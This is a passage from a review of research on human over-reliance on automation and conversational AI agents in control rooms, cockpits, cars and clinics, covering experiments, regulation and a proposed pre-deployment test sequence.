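- Operators need time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such time.
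- Even highly motivated people can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

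Bainbridge also noted that people following a computer's advice respond more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and they get no practice at working them out. In one early experiment, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their workload. Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check a computer's decisions, the computer must make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow. An agent that explains itself in ordinary language meets this condition only if the operator can compare the explanation with readings from the plant.

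A 1972 study described in the paper goes against the idea that people over-rely more when they are busy. Participants let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, perhaps because they trusted themselves more when it mattered. Operators may take over under pressure if they know the job well, but they can't if they have never done it by hand.

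### What happens when the automation fails

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested whether more automation helps people while it works but harms their performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), they call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of a system from least to most automated and calculated how well that order matched the order of the results. A correlation of 1 means results always rose with automation, and −1 means they always fell.

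| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. The workload result is the least consistent of the four, because two experiments found that more automation strongly increased workload.

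The trade-off was sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. The correlations were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments tested a breakdown, so the second figure is much less reliable than it looks.

A conversational agent can switch between two kinds of automation within one exchange. It analyses information when an operator asks "What changed first?" and chooses an action when the operator asks "What should I do?" How automated the work is therefore depends on what operators ask, sometimes when tired or hurried, as well as on the system's design.

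In these experiments, the automation stopped and people had to carry on by hand, so they knew it had failed, but a language model that gives a wrong diagnosis appears to be working normally. The results are therefore probably more relevant to an agent that loses its connection than to one that confidently gives a wrong answer.

Most of the participants were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested professional operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Crews used a manual version of a procedure system or one of three more automated versions, and the researchers found no trade-off from increasing the degree of automation.

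Wickens and colleagues reply that a valve in the plant failed but the procedure system never did, and that a good procedure system might well help a crew deal with a failed valve. They add that there were few crews, and that the operators' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of touch as automation increased. These objections are fair, though Wickens and colleagues are defending their own result. The experiment still provides some evidence that automated procedures need not make trained crews worse at handling faults in the plant. It is still an open question whether crews cope as well when the assistant itself is wrong.

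### Assistants for plant operators

The simulator study by Amazu and colleagues shows how researchers can separate an AI's contribution from that of other improvements. Their 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, had an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

1. The first group had the basic system and paper procedures.
2. The second also had a system that filtered out less important alarms.
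3. The third had the filter and procedures on the screen.
4. The fourth had all of this and advice from an AI.

Only the comparison between the third and fourth groups isolates the AI's effect. If the fourth group did better than the first, the alarm filter could be the reason. The AI was not described as a language model, and nobody conversed with it.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that AI support in a simulated control room can improve performance and reduce workload, but that situation awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the guidance. These findings match the meta-analysis. The system relied on a model of how the plant behaves, so the study gives little indication of how often a language model would be wrong.

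Work on language models for operators is at an earlier stage. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent that helps with various tasks in a reactor simulator. At the CERN physics laboratory, the *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes logging every operator command and comparing it with the AI's recommendation. Operators would also mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Together, these records could show how often operators follow advice they later judge wrong, but not what they would have done without it.

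In March 2026, Honeywell released an assistant for plant control rooms after trials with the energy companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. It uses language models along with past and live plant data, according to ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* (2026). Payne's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (2026) reports Honeywell's claim that the assistant predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes ahead.

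Ten minutes' warning would be enough to prevent many problems, and would let operators respond more calmly than they could to a sudden alarm. But the figure doesn't show how many warnings were false. If nine in ten were false, operators would have good reason to stop checking warnings, including the real ones.

### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Skitka's flight-display experiment remains a useful warning for aviation, although its participants were students, not pilots, and the aid was not conversational.

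Two newer systems bring language models into simulated cockpits. *LeRAAT* (2025) connects a language model to the X-Plane flight simulator and uses flight data, weather and aircraft information to recommend actions. The paper describes its findings, which include an initial evaluation with professional pilots, as early steps. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tests guidance that adapts to the pilot's mental state, with both novice and expert pilots. If this adaptation works, it could address the timing problem of in-car agents, but it depends on a reliable measure of cognitive load.

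In air traffic control, language models can be useful without talking to controllers on duty. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) uses them to write training scenarios, including ones with heavy traffic. Operators of reliable systems need to practise handling rare events, so this addresses one of Bainbridge's ironies. It also avoids distracting controllers or leading them to accept advice hastily, since instructors can check each scenario before anyone uses it.

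### Chatbots and dashboards for managers

The largest of these experiments with a language model involved factory managers, who have more time to think than operators do. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recruited 134 industrial decision-makers online. Each answered three increasingly complex questions about a simulated factory, using either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts that gave access to the same data.

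| Task | Score with chatbot | Score with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

Only the differences on the easiest task were statistically significant. The chatbot saved time when people needed to find something simple, but not when they had to compare and combine several pieces of information. A chart stays on the screen while people think, but with a chatbot they have to ask for each piece and keep track of the answers.

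People rated their workload on the NASA-TLX as lower with the chatbot, but this advantage shrank by more than half between the easiest and hardest tasks. By the paper's own estimate, the advantage was still statistically significant on the hardest task, although according to its discussion it disappeared. Managers with the chatbot found that task less demanding but did no better at it. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), workload differed between the two interfaces only on the first task.

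Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the change. The researchers also measured reliance with a questionnaire instead of observing it. Managers said they were about equally willing to act on either source alone, but more willing to act on the chatbot's information once they had verified it with another tool. That is sensible, but they may act differently during a busy shift.

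### Assembly, robots and warehouses

Warnings that come before a mistake can help assembly workers. In *TanCRAFT* (2026), people made an average of 0.9 mistakes when a system warned them in advance, 1.95 when it responded to mistakes, and 4.9 with no feedback. Their workload ratings rose in the same order, from 3.05 to 3.20 to 3.63.

Continuous feedback led to the fewest mistakes, but people took longer and rated it as more demanding than the advance warnings. A factory might accept the extra time and effort when a part is expensive to replace, but in a control room, constant feedback could distract operators from an alarm.

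Other tests are too small or too easy to provide much evidence about over-reliance. Nine people tried a wearable assistant with a voice interface in *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), and none made a critical assembly error while using it. Even if one user in five made such an error, there would be about a 13% chance that none of nine users did.

In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), seven volunteers told robots in ordinary language which parts of an electric-car battery to remove. All 14 resulting plans matched the volunteers' intentions. A later version of the paper, *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation*, gives an average NASA-TLX workload score of about 15 out of 100. Volunteers had to approve each plan before the robots moved, but since every plan was right, the test can't show whether they would have rejected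 a wrong one.

Conversational AI doesn't necessarily change cognitive load. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a robot helper that used a language model with one that followed a script. Eye-tracking showed no significant difference in cognitive load. People reported more confidence with the language model, although some complained of inappropriate answers and long delays.

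Warehouses were using speech long before any of these systems existed. In voice-directed picking, which is command-based, a worker wearing a headset hears which shelf to go to, reads out a short check number printed there, and then hears how many items to take. The check number catches a worker who has gone to the wrong shelf, but not a wrong instruction from the computer. A check on a language model's advice has to catch the computer's mistakes. Warehouse records can show picking speed and wrong items, but not whether someone listening to a headset is slower to notice a forklift truck.

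### An alarm, minute by minute

This example uses the plant and the fault from Amazu and colleagues' most difficult scenario. The cooling-water system fails, and only a field operator can repair it on site. Until it is repaired, the control room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating. The operator fails if a pressure switch trips within 18 minutes of the first alarm. The talking agent, the crew's actions and the timings are invented.

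| Minute | In the plant and control room | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One alarm sounds, and eleven more follow. The operator asks which came first. | It answers "low cooling-water flow" within seconds, which saves a search through the list. |
| 1 | The operator switches the cooling water to manual control. | It puts the right procedure on the screen, which saves another search. |
| 2 | The field operator radios that the cooling-water pump sounded rough on the last round. | It is halfway through a 40-second summary of the alarms, and the operator misses the message. |
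| 3 | The operator asks why the reactor is heating up. | It says that the gas entering the reactor is too hot and that the low-flow reading is probably a faulty meter. |
| 4 | The supervisor, who heard this, sends the field operator to the gas heater. The operator turns the heater down. | It stays silent, and nobody asks about the cooling water. |
| 6 | The reactor temperature levels off for a while, because the gas is now cooler. | It reports that the action is working. |
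| 11 | The field operator finds nothing wrong with the heater. | It suggests checking the cooling water. |

The field operator needs three minutes to walk to the cooling-water system and seven to repair it, so the repair ends at minute 21. If the supervisor had sent them at minute 4, the walk would have taken four minutes and the repair would have ended at minute 15.

The operator could have tested the diagnosis with one look at a display. This plant's cooling system normally brings the product down to about 67°C, and the product would still be near that temperature if only the meter were faulty. But the agent's explanation accounted for both the low reading and the heat, so nothing seemed left to explain. Turning down the heater then hid the real fault for a few minutes. Bainbridge described automatic controls that similarly hide failures by compensating for them until it is too late.

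The error was harder to catch because the agent spoke its answer aloud. The operator and the supervisor heard the same explanation at the same time, so the supervisor's agreement was not an independent check. If the agent had shown its answer only to the operator, the supervisor might have looked at the alarms and reached a different view.

If the agent's two quick answers saved a minute in all, a crew that diagnosed the fault correctly without them would have finished at minute 16, still in time. The wrong diagnosis added six minutes, and the crew had only three to spare.

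## Design measures and rules for attention-critical work

If the agent in the cooling-water example had stopped talking when the field operator came on the radio, the control room operator might have heard about the rough-sounding pump. But the agent would still have given the wrong diagnosis. Missed events and accepted errors need different remedies. A remedy for accepted errors can also make people miss more events, because most ways of getting them to check an answer take attention.

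### Choosing when an agent speaks

An agent can wait for a better moment to speak, or say nothing. Hamid and colleagues compared both options with immediate speech. In virtual reality, 41 people rode as passengers in a self-driving car while watching the road or using a phone. In one set of rides, the agent announced every event at once. In the other, it followed rules that the researchers had fixed in advance, and announced one event at once, two after 20 seconds and three not at all. People rated each event from 1 to 7:

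| Event | What the selective agent did | Interruption: immediate agent | Interruption: selective agent | Usefulness: immediate agent | Usefulness: selective agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Spoke at once | 1.90 | 2.46 | 5.88 | 5.93 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Waited | 4.34 | 2.51 | 5.10 | 4.78 |
| Later arrival time | Waited | 4.02 | 2.56 | 3.98 | 4.22 |
| Pedestrian crossing | Stayed silent | 3.68 | 1.49 | 4.71 | 2.39 |
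| Work zone | Stayed silent | 3.90 | 1.63 | 3.85 | 2.51 |
| Mild slowdown | Stayed silent | 4.39 | 2.20 | 3.56 | 2.44 |

Delaying the messages made them feel much less like interruptions, with no significant loss of usefulness. Silence was less intrusive too, but people found it less useful, even when they could see the pedestrian for themselves. Some had taken the announcements as evidence that the car had noticed the event. People who distrusted self-driving cars beforehand viewed the selective agent less favourably.

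The message about the emergency vehicle was identical in both sets of rides, yet people rated it as slightly more interrupting when it came from the selective agent. A voice may stand out more when the agent has mostly been quiet. The ratings come from passengers, so they help show which messages can wait, but not whether delaying them keeps a driver's attention on the road.

How easily drivers can handle a voice task depends on the manoeuvre they are making. Kim, Park and Lee (2020), in *Interruptibility for In-vehicle Multitasking*, analysed 1,388 spoken memory tasks that 29 people did while driving in Korea. The tasks were easier and harder versions of the digit-repeating task that Nilsson used. Drivers found the hardest version easiest to do while the car was standing still, followed by driving straight, turning and changing lanes. Harder voice tasks made their steering measurably worse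 only during lane changes.

Most of these drivers (24 of 29) said they paid less attention to the voice task, or ignored it, when the driving needed more. Some did not realise that they had answered wrongly. Putting the driving first is sensible, but an agent that asks "Shall I send it?" during a lane change may get a "yes" that the driver hardly thought about.

Software can be trained to look for better moments to interrupt a driver. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupting Drivers for Interactions*, trained a program with the same drivers, using data from the car and its surroundings. Under their strictest definition, a moment was suitable if the driver steered as well as usual, answered everything correctly and did not find it difficult to do both. The program identified such moments with 74% accuracy. Hammerschmidt, in *Designing safe context-aware AI assistants for car drivers*,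 gives 87% for the same project but does not say which definition that figure uses.

Even 74% accuracy is probably only slightly better than a program that always chose to speak would have achieved. Drivers met the first condition in about 90% of the tasks, the second in 86% and the third in 81%. The three were only weakly related, so drivers probably met all of them about two-thirds of the time, and such a program would have been right that often. Mistakes also differ in importance, since an unnecessary silence usually does little harm, while a question at the wrong moment could contribute to a crash.

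### Pausing, short replies and blocking

An agent can stop partway through speaking when driving becomes demanding, as a good passenger would. Kennington, Kousidis and colleagues (2014), in *Better Driving and Recall When In-car Information Presentation Uses Situationally-Aware Incremental Speech*, tested this with 17 people in a simulator. A voice read calendar entries while drivers watched for signals to change lanes. In one version, it paused when a signal appeared and resumed after the manoeuvre. Afterwards, drivers answered a true-or-false question about the entry.

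| Condition | Failed lane changes | Wrong answers about the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change, no speech | 5.4% | n/a |
| Lane change, speech paused | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| Lane change, speech continued | 8.3% | 15.7% |
| Speech, no lane change | n/a | 6.1% |

Pausing the speech appeared to remove the extra driving errors and many of the memory errors. The paper reports both effects as statistically significant, but the driving result is based on only 15 failures with continuous speech compared with 9 with pauses. The voice system also received the exact timing of each signal from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to detect the hazard first.

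Nine drivers preferred the voice that kept talking, three preferred the one that paused, and five had no preference. Some thought the pauses were a malfunction, and many wanted more control over them. Kennington and colleagues suggest a short spoken cue, such as "um", to signal that the driver needs to pay attention.

Pausing probably helps less in a real conversation. These drivers were only listening, so their task stopped when the voice did. A driver who is composing a reply may continue during the pause, and in the Utah experiments, responses stayed slow for several seconds after a voice task ended. It is therefore safer for an agent to hold back a question before a busy junction than to ask it and then go silent.

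Short replies reduce the time a driver spends under load. At the miss rates in Monk and colleagues' road test, a driver would miss about 1.4 extra signals during a 40-second exchange with Gemini and 0.4 during a 10-second one. This estimate assumes that load stays the same when replies are shorter, which may not hold because a terse answer can lead to follow-up questions. A terse answer may also leave out the warning that it is uncertain. Bond and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers who wanted the least distraction preferred brief, command-based exchanges, so a reply-length setting would at least suit them.

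The most restrictive option is to block some tasks while the car is moving. Jung, Kaß and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Effectiveness and user acceptance of infotainment-lockouts* with 52 people, who used a car's information system with all, some or none of its functions available. Blocking improved drivers' control of the car's sideways position but not of its speed and distance. The researchers could analyse the driving of only 26 participants, because participants chose where to do the tasks.

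A milder restriction is to interrupt a task from time to time. In *Impact of Temporary Browsing Restrictions on Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Meyer, Llaneras and Fitch (2022) found that drivers who paused while browsing a screen kept better track of the traffic than those who did not.

Both studies are about screens. For voice systems, the obvious function to block is composing long messages, which added a lot to cognitive load in the Utah tests. But drivers might then pick up their phones, which is more dangerous than dictating. If the block is optional, they may also leave it off. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) reports that few drivers use existing features that silence phone notifications in a moving car.

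An agent could also direct attention back to the road. In *Driver Assistant*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to persuade drivers in Level 3 automated cars to adjust what they were doing as road conditions changed. They report that it helped drivers stay attentive and lowered their cognitive load. At Level 3, drivers can do other things until the car signals them to take over, so the benefit may not extend to someone who is already steering.

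### Getting people to think before they accept an answer

Designers can make people commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other methods in 2021 with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to answer first, some had to ask for the AI's advice, and some had to wait for it. As a group, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

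These methods do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods worked least well for people who do not enjoy thinking hard. A method that depends on effort is likely to fail with people who are unwilling or too busy to make it.

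Answering first also takes time. If the operator in the cooling-water example had to spend 20 seconds giving their own diagnosis before each of four answers, the 80 seconds would use up nearly half of the three minutes the crew had to spare. That would still be worthwhile if it prevented the wrong diagnosis, which lost the crew six minutes. The method makes little sense for the doctor who asks for a maximum dose because they don't know it. It may also cause under-reliance, since people who have committed to an answer are often reluctant to give it up.

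A more targeted method is to ask users to question the assistant's assumptions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance more than the other methods, without raising the cognitive load they reported. Participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, although this worked less well. Combining the two methods had no clear advantage.

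An agent in a control room could give the operator something specific to check by naming one assumption and one way to test it: "This assumes the flow meter is faulty. Check the product temperature." Nobody has shown that a spoken prompt like this works during an emergency, and operators would soon tire of an agent that attached one to every answer.

### Uncertainty, sources and practice with errors

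Designers can also have an assistant signal when an answer is uncertain. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and others showed 404 people a fictional AI search tool's answers to medical questions. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. Participants read the answers, so the experiment can't show whether a doctor would notice the same phrase spoken in a noisy room.

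The warning is useful only if the assistant is more often wrong when it gives one. Suppose an assistant makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers and says it is unsure about 100 of them, including 12 of the errors. If each check takes 6 minutes and catches 80% of errors, the two policies compare like this:

| What the user checks | Time spent | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100 hours | 16 | 4 |
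| Only answers with a warning | 10 hours | about 10 | about 10 |

For restaurant recommendations, the second policy is better. For drug doses, ten uncaught errors may be too many, and users may trust an answer more because it carries no warning. But if an assistant sounds unsure about everything, people will either ignore its warnings or reject good advice.

Links to source data let people check an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The maze experiments suggest that the source has to be quick to use. The one paragraph that applies, shown beside the current plant reading, would therefore help an operator more than a manual of several thousand pages.

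A voice agent cannot give a clickable link in speech, but it can show the source on a screen or tell a doctor to check the label on the vial. Either way, the person has to look at something else for a moment. This is usually worthwhile when checking a dose. For a driver, it replaces some over-reliance with visual distraction, so an in-car agent would do better not to answer questions such as whether it is safe to overtake.

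Training with planted errors lets people experience being misled without the harm. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with help from an automated diagnostic aid. Those who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked the aid more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely. The experiment was small and followed people only briefly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes repeating such exercises at work, much as offices send staff fake phishing emails. Organisations would have to reveal each error before it did harm, and too many drills could teach staff to distrust a good assistant.

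### Rules for cars

In late 2026, the rules for drivers' attention still dealt mainly with eyes and hands. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines cover visual-manual tasks on equipment built into cars, and its 2016 proposal would extend them to phones and other portable devices. Both are voluntary. When the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed the 2013 guidelines in 2012, it listed tasks that carmakers should disable in a moving car. These include typing text messages, browsing the web and displaying more than 30 characters of text unrelated to driving, none of which a driver does when dictating a long email.

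The department said then that a third set of guidelines might address voice controls. By January 2026, according to Monk and colleagues, NHTSA had not published any. In February it announced a study instead. NHTSA plans to test 144 drivers in a simulator, 24 for each of six voice systems, including Android Auto and CarPlay (Federal Register, 2026). Drivers will do three tasks both by voice and by touchscreen, and a fourth by voice only. The researchers will record glances, steering, pupil size, heart rate and responses to the Detection Response Task (DRT). On the last drive, an obstruction will suddenly come into view.

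Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports the study but points out that the plan has no explicit driving-only condition and no benchmark task. The study can therefore show whether voice is better than a touchscreen, but not how much either impairs driving. The surprise obstruction has the same limitation, because every driver will be using voice or the touchscreen when it appears. Consumer Reports also asks NHTSA to include failed voice commands. The plan is to record errors during training, but repeating a misheard command may itself distract drivers.

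In a later notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*, NHTSA reports that it received four comments and will submit the study to the White House budget office for approval. If NHTSA writes voice guidelines, they would have to come after that. The agency also plans an experiment on "drive modes", which are versions of an interface for use in a moving car.

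Carmakers in Europe face pressure from both ratings and law to monitor drivers. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars their star ratings, now requires continuous eye and head tracking for the best results. Cars also earn credit for detecting signs of alcohol or drugs, stopping safely if the driver becomes unresponsive, and having clear controls. Auto Express reports that driver monitoring is worth 25 points from 2026, up from 2. The rating is voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, but carmakers want high ratings. Version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) dates from July.

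EU law requires a distraction warning in all new cars from July 2026. The rule defines distraction by where drivers look. The car must warn a driver who looks down, for example at a phone, for about 6 seconds at low speed or 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h. A car at 100 km/h travels 97 metres in 3.5 seconds.

Neither eye tracking nor this warning handles cognitive distraction well, because a driver absorbed in conversation tends to look straight ahead. Euro NCAP's credit for clear controls could reduce some of the load, but a car with excellent controls can still have an assistant that starts talking at a roundabout.

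### Rules for clinics, industry and aviation

Rules outside driving focus more on over-reliance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Companies must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

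Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Telling Skitka's students to verify each instruction made no measurable difference, and training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. A company that met this part of the article by showing a warning message would probably change little. The ability to disregard the output is a better safeguard, if people have the time and information to judge it.

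The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include safety components in electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Not every assistant will count as high-risk. One that searches manuals might fall outside the category even if operators act on its answers in an emergency. Cars and aircraft have their own approval laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly.

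In the United States, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on it. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of automation bias and treated software for urgent decisions as a device because doctors may have no time for that review. The same reasoning fits voice agents, since a doctor giving an injection can hardly review the basis for a recommendation.

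The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and relaxed its position on software that gives only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Such software no longer has to list alternatives that no sensible doctor would choose. But a single spoken answer gives a doctor nothing to compare it with, and software can't always determine when only one option is good.

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance in 2024 on AI that assists people or works with them as a team. The guidance includes human-factors objectives for systems that use spoken language. In November 2025 the agency proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviation regulators already expect manufacturers to show how crews will cope when equipment fails, so they are better prepared than most regulators to test how crews cope when an AI agent is wrong.

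### A test sequence before deployment

The following sequence combines the methods and results above, and is meant for an agent that people will talk to during safety-critical work. No regulator requires it. The developer and the organisation that will use the agent should agree on the limits for each step before they see any results.

1. **Measure load against two anchors.** In a simulator, people do the main task alone, then with the agent, then with OSPAN, while responding to the DRT. The first condition must really be the main task alone, unlike the route-following condition in the Gemini test. A fourth condition, asking a colleague or using a screen, shows whether the agent is worse than what it would replace. Failed requests stay in the results, and people also rate their workload.
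2. **Stage unexpected events.** Some should be obvious, like a car braking close ahead, and others should need anticipation, like a small change in heart rhythm. A true surprise works only once per person, so this step needs many people. If 20% miss the event without the agent and 40% with it, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
3. **Plant errors.** The agent gives mostly right answers and a few wrong ones, in quiet periods and busy ones, while a comparison group works without its advice. Researchers count wrong answers that people accept and right ones that they reject, because a warning that halves the first number may double the second. They should test spoken and written answers separately.
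4. **Withdraw the agent.** In one trial it stops without notice in the middle of a task, as it would if the connection failed. In another, people who have used it for several months do the work without it, and researchers compare them with their own earlier results and with a group that never had it.
5. **Monitor the agent in use.** The organisation starts with a few sites and records when the agent speaks, how often people open its sources, which answers they correct, and any near misses. Reviewers check a random sample of answers, including those nobody complained about. If they find no dangerous errors in 3,000 answers, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, which may still be too high for drug doses. After a major change to the model, the organisation repeats the third step, because staff will have adjusted their checking to the old version's mistakes.

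An agent can fail one step and still be useful in a narrower role. If surgeons miss changes in heart rhythm while it talks, the hospital could allow it between operations but not during them. If operators accept its wrong diagnoses, the plant could limit it to finding procedures and showing readings. Moving on to the fifth step, hoping monitoring will catch the problem, would mean testing the agent on patients and plant workers.
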